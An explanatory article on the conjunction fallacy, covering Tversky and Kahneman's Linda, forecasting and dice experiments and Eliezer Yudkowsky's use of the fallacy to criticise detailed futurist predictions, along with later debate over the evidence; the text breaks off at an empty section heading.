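# The conjunction fallacy on Less Wrong and in arguments about AI risk

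## What is the conjunction fallacy, and what is Less Wrong?

The conjunction fallacy is the mistake of judging "A and B" more probable than "A" alone. The best-known example involves a fictional woman called Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. At university she studied philosophy, cared deeply about discrimination and social justice, and went to anti-nuclear demonstrations. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked 142 undergraduates at the University of British Columbia whether it was more probable that Linda is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. 85% picked the feminist bank teller.

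That answer has to be wrong, whatever else is true of Linda. Imagine 1,000 women who fit her description. Suppose 20 of them are bank tellers, and 12 of those 20 are active feminists. The number of feminist bank tellers can't exceed 20, because every one of them is also a bank teller. The same reasoning works for any numbers. In symbols, P(A and B) ≤ P(A). This is the conjunction rule, and it holds whether or not A and B are related.

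In an earlier format, Tversky and Kahneman mixed the two statements in with six others and asked people to rank all eight. They expected people to notice the overlap, but most didn't. Among doctoral students in decision science at Stanford's business school, who had taken several advanced courses in probability and statistics, 85% got the Linda problem wrong, compared with 89% of undergraduates with no background in statistics.

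The two-statement version was the first of what the paper calls "a series of increasingly desperate manipulations". People might take "bank teller" to mean "bank teller and not a feminist", in which case they have made no mistake. So another version described Linda as a bank teller "whether or not" she was active in the movement, and 57% of 75 students still rated the feminist bank teller as more likely. Offered a hypothetical $10 bet on one statement or the other, 56% of 60 students bet on the conjunction. The first group in which a majority followed the rule was 64 graduate students who had taken several statistics courses and rated the two statements on a scale, and 36% of them still got it wrong. Psychologists have argued ever since about how much of this is misreading, though the review chapter *What Can the Conjunction Fallacy Tell Us About Human Reasoning?* concludes that the early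 error rates were somewhat inflated and that people still make the error when experiments control for misreading.

### Forecasters and dice

The Linda problem is about a stereotype, but another experiment in the 1983 paper is much closer to how people argue about the future. In July 1982, Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 participants at the Second International Congress on Forecasting in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations sometime in 1983. The other group estimated the probability that, in the same year, Russia would invade Poland *and* the two powers would suspend relations.

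The mean estimate was 0.14% for the break in relations and 0.47% for the invasion and the break together. (These are geometric means, which keep a few very high answers from dominating.) So the professionals rated the outcome that required more to happen as more than three times as likely.

Each forecaster saw only one version, so nobody could have read the plain version as "a break without an invasion" by contrast with the other, and no single forecaster contradicted himself. Tversky and Kahneman use "fallacy" only for errors by people who compare the two statements directly, and call a mismatch between groups a "conjunction error". Other stories produced the same pattern. Forecasters gave a probability of 0.22% to a 30% drop in American oil consumption, and 0.36% to that drop together with a dramatic rise in oil prices. UBC students gave 2.2% to a flood somewhere in North America that drowns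 more than 1,000 people, and 3.1% to a California earthquake causing such a flood.

For the dice experiment they dropped the word "probability" and put up money. Take a six-sided die with four green faces and two red ones, and roll it 20 times. Before the rolling starts, each student chooses one of three sequences, and wins $25 if that sequence turns up on successive rolls:

1. RGRRR
2. GRGRRR
3. GRRRRR

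Of the 125 students who played for real money, 65% chose GRGRRR. But GRGRRR is just RGRRR with a G in front, so any series of rolls that contains GRGRRR also contains RGRRR. A bet on RGRRR therefore wins whenever a bet on GRGRRR does, and it can also win when GRGRRR loses (if a red came just before it, for example). In 20 rolls, RGRRR turns up about 12.5% of the time and GRGRRR about 8.1%, so choosing GRGRRR reduced a student's chance of winning by about a third.

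Tversky and Kahneman showed this argument to 88 other students alongside a rival argument, that GRGRRR is more likely because its mix of colors is closer to the die's, and 76% chose the valid one. In the same exercise about Linda, however, 65% of 58 students preferred the rival argument, that she resembles a feminist more than she resembles a bank teller. People seem more willing to apply the rule to dice than to a person.

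### Representativeness

According to Tversky and Kahneman, people commit the conjunction fallacy because they swap a hard question for an easier one. *Judgment under Uncertainty*, their 1974 paper, had already described a mental shortcut called the representativeness heuristic. When people are asked how likely it is that a person belongs to some group, or that some process will produce some result, they judge by how closely the one resembles the other. A shy, tidy man with a passion for detail sounds like a librarian, so people think he probably is one, and forget that there are far more farmers than librarians.

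The shortcut often works, because common things tend to be typical. It fails when someone adds a fitting detail, which improves the resemblance but can only lower the probability. "Feminist bank teller" sounds more like Linda than "bank teller" does. GRGRRR has a larger share of green than RGRRR, so it looks more like the output of a mostly green die.

The evidence for this account is fairly direct. A separate group of 88 students ranked the statements about Linda by how closely she resembled the typical member of each class, and 85% put "feminist" above "feminist bank teller" and "feminist bank teller" above "bank teller". The statements' average rankings for resemblance and for probability were nearly the same (a correlation of 0.98). When the experimenters removed the character sketch and said only that Linda was a 31-year-old woman, almost everyone obeyed the conjunction rule. When 50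 people ranked the dice sequences by how well they represented the die, 88% put GRGRRR first and GRRRRR last.

The Poland example needs a further explanation, because the invasion is a cause rather than a likeness of anything in the question. Tversky and Kahneman treat causal links as a second source of the error. They asked 115 students about a Mr. F., picked at random from a health survey of adult men, and 58% thought it more probable that he had had a heart attack and was over 55 than that he had had a heart attack. For other students, they moved the age to an unrelated man, so that the combined statement was that Mr. F. had had a heart attack and Mr. G. was over 55. Mr. G.'s age doesn't help to explain Mr. F.'s heart attack, and the error rate fell to 29%.

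In the same way, an invasion of Poland gives the superpowers a reason to break off relations. People can easily ask how likely a break would be *if* Russia invaded, and the answer is fairly high. Tversky and Kahneman suggest that this answer then raises people's estimate that both events will happen, even though they haven't deliberately confused the two questions.

They also warned that they had designed the problems to bring out the error, so none of these numbers, including the 85% rate, measures how often people make it in ordinary life.

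### Multiplying, adding alternatives, and keeping score

The conjunction rule only sets a ceiling. The chain rule gives the actual figure:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A)

"P(B given A)" is a conditional probability, the probability of B assuming that A is true. Among the 1,000 imaginary women, the probability of being a bank teller is 20 in 1,000, or 0.02. The probability that a woman is a feminist, given that she is a bank teller, is 12 in 20, or 0.6. The product of the two is 0.012, or 12 in 1,000, which matches the earlier count of 12 feminist bank tellers.

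It is easy to leave out "given A" and get the wrong answer. Suppose 800 of the 1,000 women are feminists. Multiplying 0.02 by 0.8 gives an estimate of 16 feminist bank tellers, but there are 12, because the tellers in this sample are less often feminists than the other women. In a longer chain, each new probability must be conditional on all the earlier steps.

A disjunction, "A or B", behaves the opposite way: each alternative you add can only raise the probability or leave it where it was. When there are *n* independent alternatives and each has probability *p*, the probability that at least one comes true is

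1 − (1 − p)^n

The formula subtracts the chance that every alternative fails from 1. If 10% of the marbles in a bag are red and you draw seven times, putting the marble back after each draw, each draw has a 0.9 chance of missing red. The chance that all seven miss is 0.9 to the seventh power, or about 0.48, so the chance of drawing at least one red is about 0.52. This calculation assumes the draws are independent. If seven alternatives, each with a 10% chance, always came true or failed together, the chance of at least one coming true would be only 10%.

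People misjudge both kinds of compound event. Tversky and Kahneman describe a study in which Maya Bar-Hillel let people choose between bets. One was the bet just described, with its 52% chance of winning. The others were to draw red once from a bag that was half red, and to draw red seven times in a row from a bag that was 90% red, which has about a 48% chance. Most people preferred the seven in a row to the single draw, and the single draw to the "at least one" bet, so they chose the worse bet both times. Tversky and Kahneman argue that people start from the probability of one draw (90% or 10%) and don't adjust it enough. They expected this to make people too hopeful about plans, where every step has to succeed, and too relaxed about complex systems such as nuclear reactors, which can fail if any one essential part does.

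None of these rules can show whether a single estimate is any good. If a forecaster gives 0.47% to an event in 1983 and it doesn't happen, that is little evidence that the estimate was right. With many forecasts, one can check calibration, the match between stated confidence and the frequency of being right. If someone gives 80% to each of 50 claims, about 40 of them should come true. The conjunction rule can expose a contradiction between two forecasts as soon as they are made, while checking calibration requires the outcomes of many forecasts. A person can follow the conjunction rule and still be poorly calibrated, or the reverse.

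People also did poorly in early studies of calibration. Experimenters asked them for a low and a high estimate of an unknown quantity, chosen so that the true value would fall between the two 98% of the time. In most of the studies that Tversky and Kahneman reviewed in 1974, about 30% of the true values fell outside the range, compared with the 2% expected from a well-calibrated group.

### Yudkowsky, the Singularity Institute and Less Wrong

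A finding about overconfidence first drew Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and AI theorist, to this research. He founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI) in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins, according to the EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. He has spent his career there, arguing that machines smarter than people could destroy humanity unless someone first works out how to make them safe.

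SIAI is a small nonprofit. It changed its name to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in January 2013, after Singularity University took over its conference, the Singularity Summit, and the two organizations' names had become confusing. MIRI (2013) said its mission remained "to ensure that the creation of smarter-than-human intelligence benefits society."

Yudkowsky (2006), in *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgment of global risks*, partly explains why such a group would study the psychology of judgment. He came across a casual description of an overconfidence experiment online and found it so hard to believe that he wrote to the author to ask whether it was real. The author referred him to an academic collection on heuristics and biases. Yudkowsky dates his interest in the field to 2003. In *Re: Anti-singularity spam*, a message to the SL4 mailing list, Yudkowsky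 (2006) says that he then had to throw out all his earlier futurism and start over. He had once put a 90% chance on someone developing AI between 2005 and 2025, with the peak in 2018. By 2006 he thought this "complete gibberish" and could not say where he had got the numbers.

Yudkowsky gives reasons for studying bias besides his own embarrassment. Human extinction has never happened, so people can't learn from experience of it and may underrate the risk. Expertise in AI or nanotechnology doesn't make someone good at judging its dangers. High stakes won't fix the problem either. He cites experiments in which paying people for good answers failed to remove their biases, and reasons that people who err because they don't know how to do better will still err when survival depends on it.

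He also needed colleagues. According to LessWrong's *History of Less Wrong*, he had set up a mailing list around 2001 and grew frustrated that its members could not think in ways he considered obviously rational. He then worked on AI safety directly, made less progress than he wanted, and turned to teaching the reasoning skills he believed the work required. From November 2006 he did this on Overcoming Bias, a group blog where he and the economist Robin Hanson were the main contributors. In early 2009 his posts became the starting material for Less Wrong, a new community blog where readers could also write posts.

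Yudkowsky published those early essays, known as the Sequences, from 2006 to 2009. *A brief history of LessWrong* describes them as a series of daily posts, and an edited version later came out as *Rationality: A-Z*. In one of his posts, *Conjunction Fallacy*, he retold the story of the forecasters and Poland, then asked his readers how many details their favorite futurist adds to a prediction.

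## What did Yudkowsky first use the fallacy to argue?

More than a year before he asked blog readers about their favorite futurist, Yudkowsky had made the same complaint about Ray Kurzweil. Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near* is about the coming of intelligence beyond the human level. *The Singularity Is Far*, by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, gives Kurzweil's date for this as about 2045 and lists advances in AI and neuroscience among the causes. On May 3, 2006, Bob Seidensticker asked Yudkowsky on the SL4 mailing list whether Kurzweil was a sound thinker or a loose cannon.

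Yudkowsky wrote that Kurzweil was serious and honest and had gone to real trouble to support his main points. Yudkowsky's largest criticism of Kurzweil's book was that it had "far, far too many details to be true". He gave two examples. AI by any route is more probable than AI by reverse-engineering the human brain. Smarter-than-human intelligence of some form is also more probable than the specific version Kurzweil described, in which people merge with their AIs through better and better brain-computer interfaces and then use medical nanotechnology to add neurons, until the biological brain is a small part of the whole.

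Yudkowsky saw a problem with this criticism. A detailed physics textbook also makes a huge number of claims, and nobody rejects it for that. So he admitted that he ought to pick a specific detail from Kurzweil and argue at length that it was wrong, but he didn't. He said only that he found these justifications improbable and the predictions they supported probable, "as vaguely stated", and that readers had no reason to take his word for it.

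Counting details alone proves little. Suppose a textbook makes 1,000 independent claims, each with a 99.9% chance of being right. The chance that the book contains no errors is 0.999 to the thousandth power, or about 37%. A student can still rely on any page of it, even though the book probably has an error somewhere. Similarly, even if Kurzweil's book almost certainly contained mistakes, its main prediction could still be correct, and Yudkowsky thought it probably was.

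Yudkowsky didn't blame Kurzweil much. Serious futurists were all self-taught, with no standard reading list that included cognitive biases, and he suspected that most scientists in Kurzweil's place would have made the same mistake. He had, after all, thrown out his own early futurism. He was gloomier about popular futurism, and thought it would be easier to build an AI than to stop people from predicting when AI would arrive. About two hours later, in *The Conjunction Fallacy Fallacy*, another list member, Richard Loosemore (2006), objected to the whole line of argument.

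### Paying for the vivid threat

Much of the SL4 message was an extract from a chapter Yudkowsky had just written on cognitive biases and global risks, for a collection edited by Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković. In the chapter he applies the fallacy to what people will pay for, rather than to whether to believe a book, as he had with Kurzweil. People who think a danger is more likely when it is described in detail may spend money guarding against the wrong dangers.

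His evidence came from a study of insurance by Johnson, Hershey, Meszaros and colleagues (1993), in *Framing, probability distortions, and insurance decisions*. MBA students at Wharton, the University of Pennsylvania's business school, were about to travel to Bangkok as part of their degree. The researchers asked separate groups how much they would pay for terrorism insurance. Yudkowsky reports the average answers:

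| What the policy covers | Average offer |
|---|---|
| The flight from Thailand to the US | $17.19 |
| The round-trip flight | $13.90 |
| The complete trip | $7.44 |

An attack on the flight home would trigger all three policies, while an attack on a Bangkok hotel would trigger only the policy for the complete trip. The complete-trip policy should therefore be worth at least as much as either of the others, but students offered less than half as much for it as for the policy on the flight home.

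The logic is the same as with Linda, even though none of the policies contains an "and". Attacks on the flight home are some of the attacks that could happen during the trip, just as feminist bank tellers are some of the bank tellers. Yudkowsky's explanation was that a flight brings many possible causes of terrorism to mind, while a trip doesn't. Respondents in the same research also said they would pay more for hospital insurance covering "any disease or accident" than for hospital insurance covering a stay "for any reason".

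As with the forecasters in Istanbul, no student contradicted himself, because each group priced only one policy. The choices were also hypothetical, although Johnson and colleagues thought examples from real insurance markets suggested the same effect.

Yudkowsky suggested that people might make this mistake with much larger sums. They might pay more for diplomacy to prevent China from waging a nanotechnological war (one fought with molecule-sized machines) than for an engineering project to defend against a nanotechnological attack by anyone. The engineering project sounds duller but covers more possible attacks. He preferred measures, such as colonizing space, that would make humanity harder to wipe out whatever the threat.

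The conjunction rule implies that an attack from any source is at least as likely as an attack from China. But diplomacy could still be the better investment if it cost much less than the shield, or if the engineers couldn't make the shield work.

Yudkowsky took another example from counterterrorism. In *Movie-Plot Threats*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2005) complained that American officials were defending against the plots of action movies instead of the broad threat of terrorism. He wrote that people imagine terrorist scuba divers armed with almanacs, or anthrax spread from crop dusters. Protecting the Super Bowl has more emotional force than a vague resolve to defend against terrorism.

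Schneier applied this to budgets in *Toward a Truly Safer Nation*, written after Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in August 2005. He argued that officials will guess wrong because there are millions of possible attacks, and that the billions they spend on defending airlines do no good if terrorists bomb crowded shopping malls. He wanted the money to go to intelligence-gathering and emergency response, which help whatever the terrorists are plotting. Emergency response also helps after a hurricane. The New Orleans police had no backup communications system, so officers couldn't talk to each other once the power failed.

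### Detailed reassurances

Detail can make people feel too safe as well as too frightened. Yudkowsky describes a kind of argument in which someone says that X is no threat to humanity's survival because of A, B, C, D and E, when the failure of any one of the five could mean extinction. In his example, someone says there is no need to worry about nanotechnological war because a UN commission will take care of it. For this to be true:

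- The commission must develop the technology before anyone else.
- It must stop the technology from spreading until an "active shield" is ready.
- The shield must be able to stop every outbreak, accidental or malicious, that the nanotechnology of the day could produce.
- All this must last indefinitely.

If an argument rests on five independent conditions, each 90% likely, all five will hold only 59% of the time, which leaves a 41% chance of a possibly fatal failure. A listener who finds each condition fairly believable may still come away feeling safe.

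The argument would be very different if any one of the five were enough to keep everyone safe. Five independent safeguards that each work half the time will all fail together about 3% of the time. Before multiplying the probabilities, one has to check whether the speaker's conclusion requires every item on the list or just one. This also applies to lists of reasons to be afraid.

Yudkowsky connected these cases to people's tendency to overestimate the probability of "and" events and underestimate that of "or" events. The founder of a company has to judge both, because the company needs funding, competent employees and willing customers all at once, while any one of several setbacks could end it, such as a bank refusing a loan or the lead scientist dying. He suggests this may help explain why only 44% of new ventures survive for four years. That figure by itself is weak evidence of misjudgment,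 because a founder who knows the odds may still think the possible reward is worth the risk.

He also quotes the psychologist Robyn Dawes, who noticed that lawyers' closing speeches avoid "either this or that or the other could have occurred" and favor conjunctions, although the "or" version is more probable. In a passage that Yudkowsky cut from the chapter but posted to SL4, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff explains that a story can be no more probable than its weakest link, but listeners let strong links make up for weak ones. Lawyers exploit this by burying their weakest link near the beginning and finishing with a run of points that nobody can dispute.

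Yudkowsky adds that human extinction in the next century is an "or" event, because any of the risks in the book could cause it, or something that none of the contributors foresaw. He says this makes for an "awkward and unpoetic-sounding prophecy" for a futurist.

### Leaping back from "and"

Yudkowsky (2007) turned these observations into advice in *Burdensome Details*, published on September 20. The epigraph comes from Gilbert and Sullivan's comic opera *The Mikado*, where Pooh-Bah speaks of "merely corroborative detail" that makes an unconvincing story sound true.

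Yudkowsky calls the obvious advice, to compare the longer statement with the shorter one, a band-aid. It helps someone who sees both statements about Linda side by side, but each forecaster in Istanbul saw only one statement and didn't know that the experiment was about conjunctions.

He answers that they would have had to notice the word "and", and not just be wary of it but "leap back from it". He thinks they should have been shocked that anyone would ask them to endorse two details at once, and should have cut their estimate by a factor of at least four.

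The factor of four is roughly what the experiment requires. Dividing the forecasters' 0.47% estimate for the invasion and the break together by four gives just under 0.12%, which is lower than the 0.14% for the break alone.

But this assumes that 0.14% was about right. A reader of *Conjunction Fallacy*, the companion post, pointed out that a forecaster who knows all about the fallacy is "still pretty helpless" in this experiment. Even if he could work out what he would have said about the other version, he wouldn't know which of his two estimates was wrong. Suppose the true chance of a break was 1%, and an invasion of Poland accounted for about half of that. The forecasters who read about Poland would then have been about right, and dividing their estimate by four would have made it less accurate.

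Yudkowsky's other suggestion deals with this case better. He says it might have helped to think about possible reasons for a break, because the question covered a break for *any* reason. Forecasters who did this might have given an estimate higher than 0.14%. In the comments, Nick Tarleton made a related objection to Yudkowsky that the other group's mistake may have been failing to imagine a likely cause, which the mention of Poland could have brought to mind.

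### Adding instead of averaging

*Burdensome Details* also discusses an experiment by Tversky and Kahneman in which 68% of participants thought Ronald Reagan was more likely to provide federal support for unwed mothers *and* cut federal funding for local governments than to provide that support. In Yudkowsky's account, supporting unwed mothers sounds unlike Reagan and cutting funding for local governments sounds very like him, so people let the two "average out".

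He proposes measuring the "absurdity" of each claim in bits and adding them. One bit corresponds to a coin flip, and each further bit halves the probability again:

absurdity in bits = −log₂(probability)

He assigns 1 bit to the cuts, which might or might not happen, and 4 bits to the support for unwed mothers, which seems very unlikely. The table converts the bits into probabilities.

| Prediction | Bits | Probability |
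|---|---|---|
| Cuts to local governments | 1 | 1 in 2 |
| Support for unwed mothers | 4 | 1 in 16, or about 6% |
| Both, by adding | 5 | 1 in 32, or about 3% |
| Both, by averaging | 2.5 | about 18% |

Adding bits is the same as multiplying probabilities, and 1/2 × 1/16 is 1/32. Someone who averages the bits instead gets 2.5, or about 18%, and so judges the pair of policies nearly three times as likely as the support for unwed mothers alone. Addition prevents this error because a further claim can never lower the total below the 4 bits for the unlikely part. Yudkowsky also offers a version without numbers, in which the unlikely policy counts as a strike and one strike is enough to rule out the prediction about Reagan.

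The second number has to be conditional, as in the chain rule. Yudkowsky's sum is right only if the chance of cuts is still one in two given that Reagan supports unwed mothers. A reader, JoshSN, suggested that Reagan might offer the support as part of a deal to get his cuts. If he would offer it only as part of such a deal, the cuts would be certain given the support, so they would add zero bits and the total would be 4. Another reader, JDM, replied that even then the two statements would only be equally likely.

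Yudkowsky gives similar advice about the dice. A student could find the better bet by noticing that GRGRRR contains RGRRR, or by calculating the chances, but he calls noticing the overlap another band-aid, and exact calculation is often impossible. He would rather the student bet on RGRRR because it is short. The essay gets its name from his wish that people feel Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simpler explanations, so strongly that they experience each added detail as a burden, "even a single extra roll of the dice".

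The rule of thumb "choose the shorter one" can fail. With this die, six greens in a row have a chance of about 8.8%, and five reds in a row have a chance of about 0.4%. The longer sequence can be more likely because it doesn't contain the shorter one. The conjunction rule applies only when comparing a story with its own parts, so it can't be used to rank a long story against a short one about something else.

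### Replicating universes and a war with China

Yudkowsky then describes a conversation with someone who had been listening to an "incautious futurist". The theory that had mesmerized this person was about universes that reproduce. It had several parts:

- Universes replicate.
- They do so through black holes.
- Advanced civilizations manufacture the black holes.
- The civilizations do this because universes have evolved to make them do it.

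Yudkowsky explained the Poland experiment, and the man asked what it had to do with anything. Yudkowsky answered that universes are more likely to replicate for any reason at all than in this particular way.

Yudkowsky thought the futurist's mistake was to present a package and then support only one item in it. He writes that support for the claim that universes replicate "is not support for the package". That's a little too strong, because evidence for one part of a conjunction usually makes the whole more probable, even if it doesn't support the other parts. Suppose that, if universes replicate, there is a 1% chance that they do so in the way the futurist described. Then even a perfect proof of replication would only raise the package's probability to 1%, and the futurist would have been wrong to believe it.

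So he tells readers to separate the claims in a prediction and ask how anyone knows each one. He applies this to a more detailed version of the nanotechnological war from his chapter, in which China refuses to abide by an international control agreement and an arms race follows. He asks how the futurist knows that it will be China and "Where did that specific detail come from?"

It is a fair question but not a refutation, because a futurist with good evidence about China's plans could answer it. If he has no such evidence, he can replace "China" with "some country" and lose only a vivid detail.

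### Was an AI takeover among his targets?

None of the futures Yudkowsky attacked in these three texts was about AI taking over the world. Kurzweil's was a hopeful story about people merging with machines. The war with China and the UN commission that was supposed to prevent it were both about nanotechnology. Schneier's movie plots were about terrorists, and the replicating universes came from speculative cosmology.

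In the SL4 message, Yudkowsky thought the plain claim "Someone will create AI" was probable, but doubted the added detail that they would do it by reverse-engineering the brain. The conjunction section of the chapter mentions AI only in a cross-reference. Right after mentioning space colonization, Yudkowsky cites his other contribution to the same book, *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), as a source of strategies that might protect humanity against many threats at once.

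He came closer to criticizing his own field in the material he cut from the chapter. He wrote there that quite a few positions on existential risks (threats to humanity's survival) were "absurdly detailed", but didn't say whose positions he meant.

Yudkowsky did object to one kind of AI story at about the same time, but he gave the mistake a different name. When he mentioned advanced AI, people often asked whether he meant something like the *Terminator* films or *The Matrix*. In *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*, Yudkowsky (2007) rejected the comparison because it used fiction as a starting point for discussing the real future.

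The conjunction rule also applies to AI takeover, and a reader of *Burdensome Details* made that connection in a comment years later. The reader wrote that "AI overlords" seem dubious, but that people can suddenly imagine them when a storyteller adds white-coated researchers, misguided investments and out-of-control corporations.

### When a detail does no harm

Yudkowsky ends *Burdensome Details* with two lines that also appear in his *Twelve Virtues of Rationality*, a short list of precepts. One of them is "There is no straw that lacks the power to break your back." Taken literally, that would be a reason to reject even a physics textbook, because a textbook makes many detailed claims.

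By Yudkowsky's own measure, a detail that is 50% likely given the rest of the story lowers the story's probability by one bit, which halves it. A detail that is 99% likely lowers it by only about 0.014 bits, so it would take 69 of them to halve the probability. Penalizing every added detail equally ignores this difference. The penalty should depend on how much evidence there is for each detail given the others, and there is plenty for the textbook's details.

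Even a disaster as specific as a movie plot can be worth preparing for when there is good reason to expect it. Fred Page, a reader of Schneier's post on movie plots, worried that its paragraph on Katrina would mislead people. He wrote that, unlike terrorists, the weather can't switch to another kind of attack, and that one of the strongest hurricanes will eventually hit New Orleans if the city stays where it is without protection against them. Schneier replied that the paragraph was bad and that he had already asked for it to be removed.

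Ordinary conversation may also train people to trust details. One reader suggested to Yudkowsky that the human sense of what is likely to be true developed for catching liars. Someone who saw a crime can give the time and place, while someone who is making it up may struggle to. A witness's details can therefore be evidence that he was there, but a futurist's details about 2045 can't be evidence of that kind, because he hasn't seen it.

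A detail can also be harmless because the conclusion doesn't need it. Yudkowsky's example is his own suspicion that Kurzweil had made this mistake because he hadn't read the research on biases. Giving this cause would have made Yudkowsky's criticism more convincing, but it would also have given him one more chance to be wrong. The criticism didn't depend on what Kurzweil had read, so Yudkowsky decided he might as well leave the suspicion out of his thesis.

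The same test works on Kurzweil's own argument. Even if nobody ever reverse-engineers the brain, somebody may still create AI by another method, so refuting that detail doesn't refute the prediction. But if brain research were Kurzweil's only reason for expecting AI, refuting that detail would leave him with no grounds for the prediction, even though it could still come true. Whether China is essential to the nanotechnological war scenario also depends on the conclusion someone wants to draw. Someone arguing that the world should prepare for such a war can drop China from the story, but someone arguing for a treaty with China has to keep it.

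A reader called Richard replied to Yudkowsky that most detailed scenarios about the future are meant to say only that "something like this will happen". He wrote that many people find abstract warnings hard to follow, and that *Frankenstein* conveys the danger of reckless experiments vividly, even though it has almost no chance of coming true as written. He also saw a danger in this method, because some readers will mistake the fictional details for the claim itself.

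## Does the psychology support the lesson he drew?

Richard Loosemore's reply to Yudkowsky in May 2006 was mostly about the experiments. Loosemore argued that in ordinary conversation people would hear "Linda is a bank teller" as "Linda is a bank teller and NOT active in the feminist movement", and that anyone who wanted the strictly logical comparison would normally add that Linda might or might not be active in the movement. He thought the experimenters had mistaken a sophisticated skill, filling in what a question leaves out, for a defect.

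He knew this couldn't explain the flood experiment, in which each student saw only one version. He suggested that the students who rated a flood killing more than 1,000 people never thought of an earthquake as a cause. They remembered ordinary floods, few of which kill that many, and gave a low figure. The other students, he thought, were prompted to think of an earthquake, assumed it could cause a flood, and gave roughly the probability of a deadly earthquake. He said someone would have to test this.

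These objections target two different claims. The first is that people who see both "A" and "A and B" often rate "A and B" higher. The second is that a detailed forecast, read on its own, gets a higher probability than a plainer one would. Yudkowsky's lesson about futurists depends on the second claim, because someone reading Kurzweil has no plainer version to compare. The lesson also depends on the higher probability being the mistaken one, which it wouldn't be if people rated the plain flood too low because they forgot about earthquakes.

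Yudkowsky replied only about the wording. He wrote "Old, old, old alternative hypothesis disconfirmed a dozen ways from Tuesday" and told Loosemore to read the literature. Loosemore then admitted that he had tried the dice problem in a hurry and picked GRGRRR himself. He had noticed the proportions of green and red but missed that one sequence was shorter. On August 25, Yudkowsky answered that this was judgment by representativeness "in a nutshell". He agreed that such shortcuts are often useful, but he didn't mention the flood.

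### Yudkowsky's evidence

Yudkowsky made the case at more length in *Conjunction Controversy*, a post from September 20, 2007. *Debating the conjunction fallacy* (Collins, 2019) reprints much of it. He begins by saying that most bank tellers, even those who once went to anti-nuclear demonstrations, are probably not active feminists. So even people who misread "bank teller" as "bank teller and not a feminist" should rank it as more probable than "feminist bank teller."

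This argument is weak. If 12 of the 20 bank tellers who fit Linda's description are feminists, as in the example of the 1,000 women, then someone who misreads the question is right to pick the feminist teller. The review chapter *What Can the Conjunction Fallacy Tell Us About Human Reasoning?* also treats the non-feminist teller as less likely.

His experiments are better evidence. In one, 86 people ranked five statements about Linda, and each person's list contained either "bank teller" or "feminist bank teller", but not both. The feminist bank teller got an average rank of 3.3 and the plain bank teller 4.4, where 1 is the most probable. As with the forecasters in Istanbul, the misreading can't explain the difference.

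In another study, Tversky and Kahneman asked 103 doctors to rank symptoms by how likely a patient was to have them. One patient was a 55-year-old woman with a blood clot in her lungs. Shortness of breath is typical of this condition, and partial paralysis is very untypical. Across the problems, an average of 91% of the doctors who saw both options ranked a pair like "shortness of breath and partial paralysis" above the untypical symptom alone. The instructions reminded them that a patient could have several symptoms. Afterwards, 60 of 62 doctors said they had taken a listed symptom to be one of the patient's symptoms, not the only one. When the researchers showed another 24 doctors their mistakes, most seemed surprised and dismayed, and none defended their answers.

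Yudkowsky's "ultimate proof" is the correlation between how much the statements resemble Linda and how probable people judge them to be. He cites a figure of 0.99 from a 2002 chapter by Kahneman and Shane Frederick. The figure in the 1983 paper is almost the same, at 0.98.

The correlation proves less than he thought. Linda resembles an active feminist, but she also probably is one given her description, and the description is strong evidence that she is. Ranking by resemblance, by probability or by strength of evidence would produce much the same order, so researchers need cases where the rankings differ to tell which one people use.

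Yudkowsky concluded that the conventional interpretation "has been nearly absolutely nailed down". The Less Wrong wiki's moral, reprinted in *[SEQ RERUN] Conjunction Controversy (Or, How They Nail It Down)*, was that a reader who thinks of another interpretation of a famous experiment should remember that scientists are generally smart and ask how they ruled it out. That's a good question, but in this case psychologists had been arguing over the answer for years.

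### What do people mean by "probable"?

In everyday speech, a "probable" story can mean a believable one. Hertwig and Gigerenzer (1999) argue in *The 'Conjunction Fallacy' Revisited* that the Linda problem pushes people toward this meaning. Listeners normally assume that what they are told is relevant, and the description of Linda would be irrelevant if the question were purely mathematical.

Hertwig and Gigerenzer gave the Linda problem to 18 students in Munich, and 15 of them (83%) broke the conjunction rule. They then asked each student to explain "probability" to an imaginary person who spoke poor German. Only 7 of the 39 explanations were mathematical, and the most common was "possibility". When 20 other students estimated how many of 200 women like Linda fit each description, none broke the rule. Across the studies they compared, the median error rate was 87% when people ranked probabilities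 and 17% when they estimated frequencies.

The word "probability" does not explain the whole 70-point gap. People in the first kind of study ranked statements, while people in the second kind gave numbers, and Hertwig and Gigerenzer themselves attribute about 30 points to this difference.

They also asked some students in Salzburg to rate how typical Linda was of each group before judging the probabilities. The extra question gave the description a purpose, so the students no longer had to read "probable" as "typical" to make sense of it. The error rate fell from 88% to 59%, and from 82% to 27% among students who thought aloud. Wording clearly matters a lot, though 59% is still a majority.

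Other researchers have tested the misreadings directly. Some added "bank teller and not a feminist" as a third option, so that people would have no reason to read "bank teller" as meaning that. According to the review chapter, this reduced the error, but it remained prevalent. Others let people bet on future events for real money and reminded them that a bet on two events would win only if both happened. Most people still made the mistake, even though someone who wants to win a bet has no reason to choose the more believable story over the more likely one.

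Paying people for correct answers helps a little. *The effect of incentivization on the conjunction fallacy in judgments* (2023), a meta-analysis of 3,276 people, found that payment multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 1.4. If 20% of a group would have answered correctly without payment, that would raise the share to about 26%. Talking to other people seems to help much more. Charness, Karni and Levin, in *On the Conjunction Fallacy in Probability Judgment*, report that errors fell sharply when people could consult each other, especially in groups of three. They doubt that the fallacy matters much for real economic decisions.

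People also make the mistake when there is no personality to judge. In an experiment by Fisk and Slattery, a single player wins by drawing a blue chip from a bag of two blue chips and eight red ones. A team of two wins only if both draw blue, one from an identical bag and the other from a bag of eight blue chips and two red. The single player has a 20% chance of winning and the team has 0.2 × 0.8, or 16%, but 29% of adults picked the team.

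Marshall and Meins (2026), in *Probability errors in adults' and children's decision-making*, found that adults who made more mistakes about the chips also tended to make more about people. Thinking aloud reduced their mistakes about people but not about chips, which suggests that the two kinds of mistake don't have entirely the same cause.

The evidence is strong that people commit the conjunction fallacy when they can see both options, although how often they do depends heavily on the wording and the task.

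### Reading one version alone

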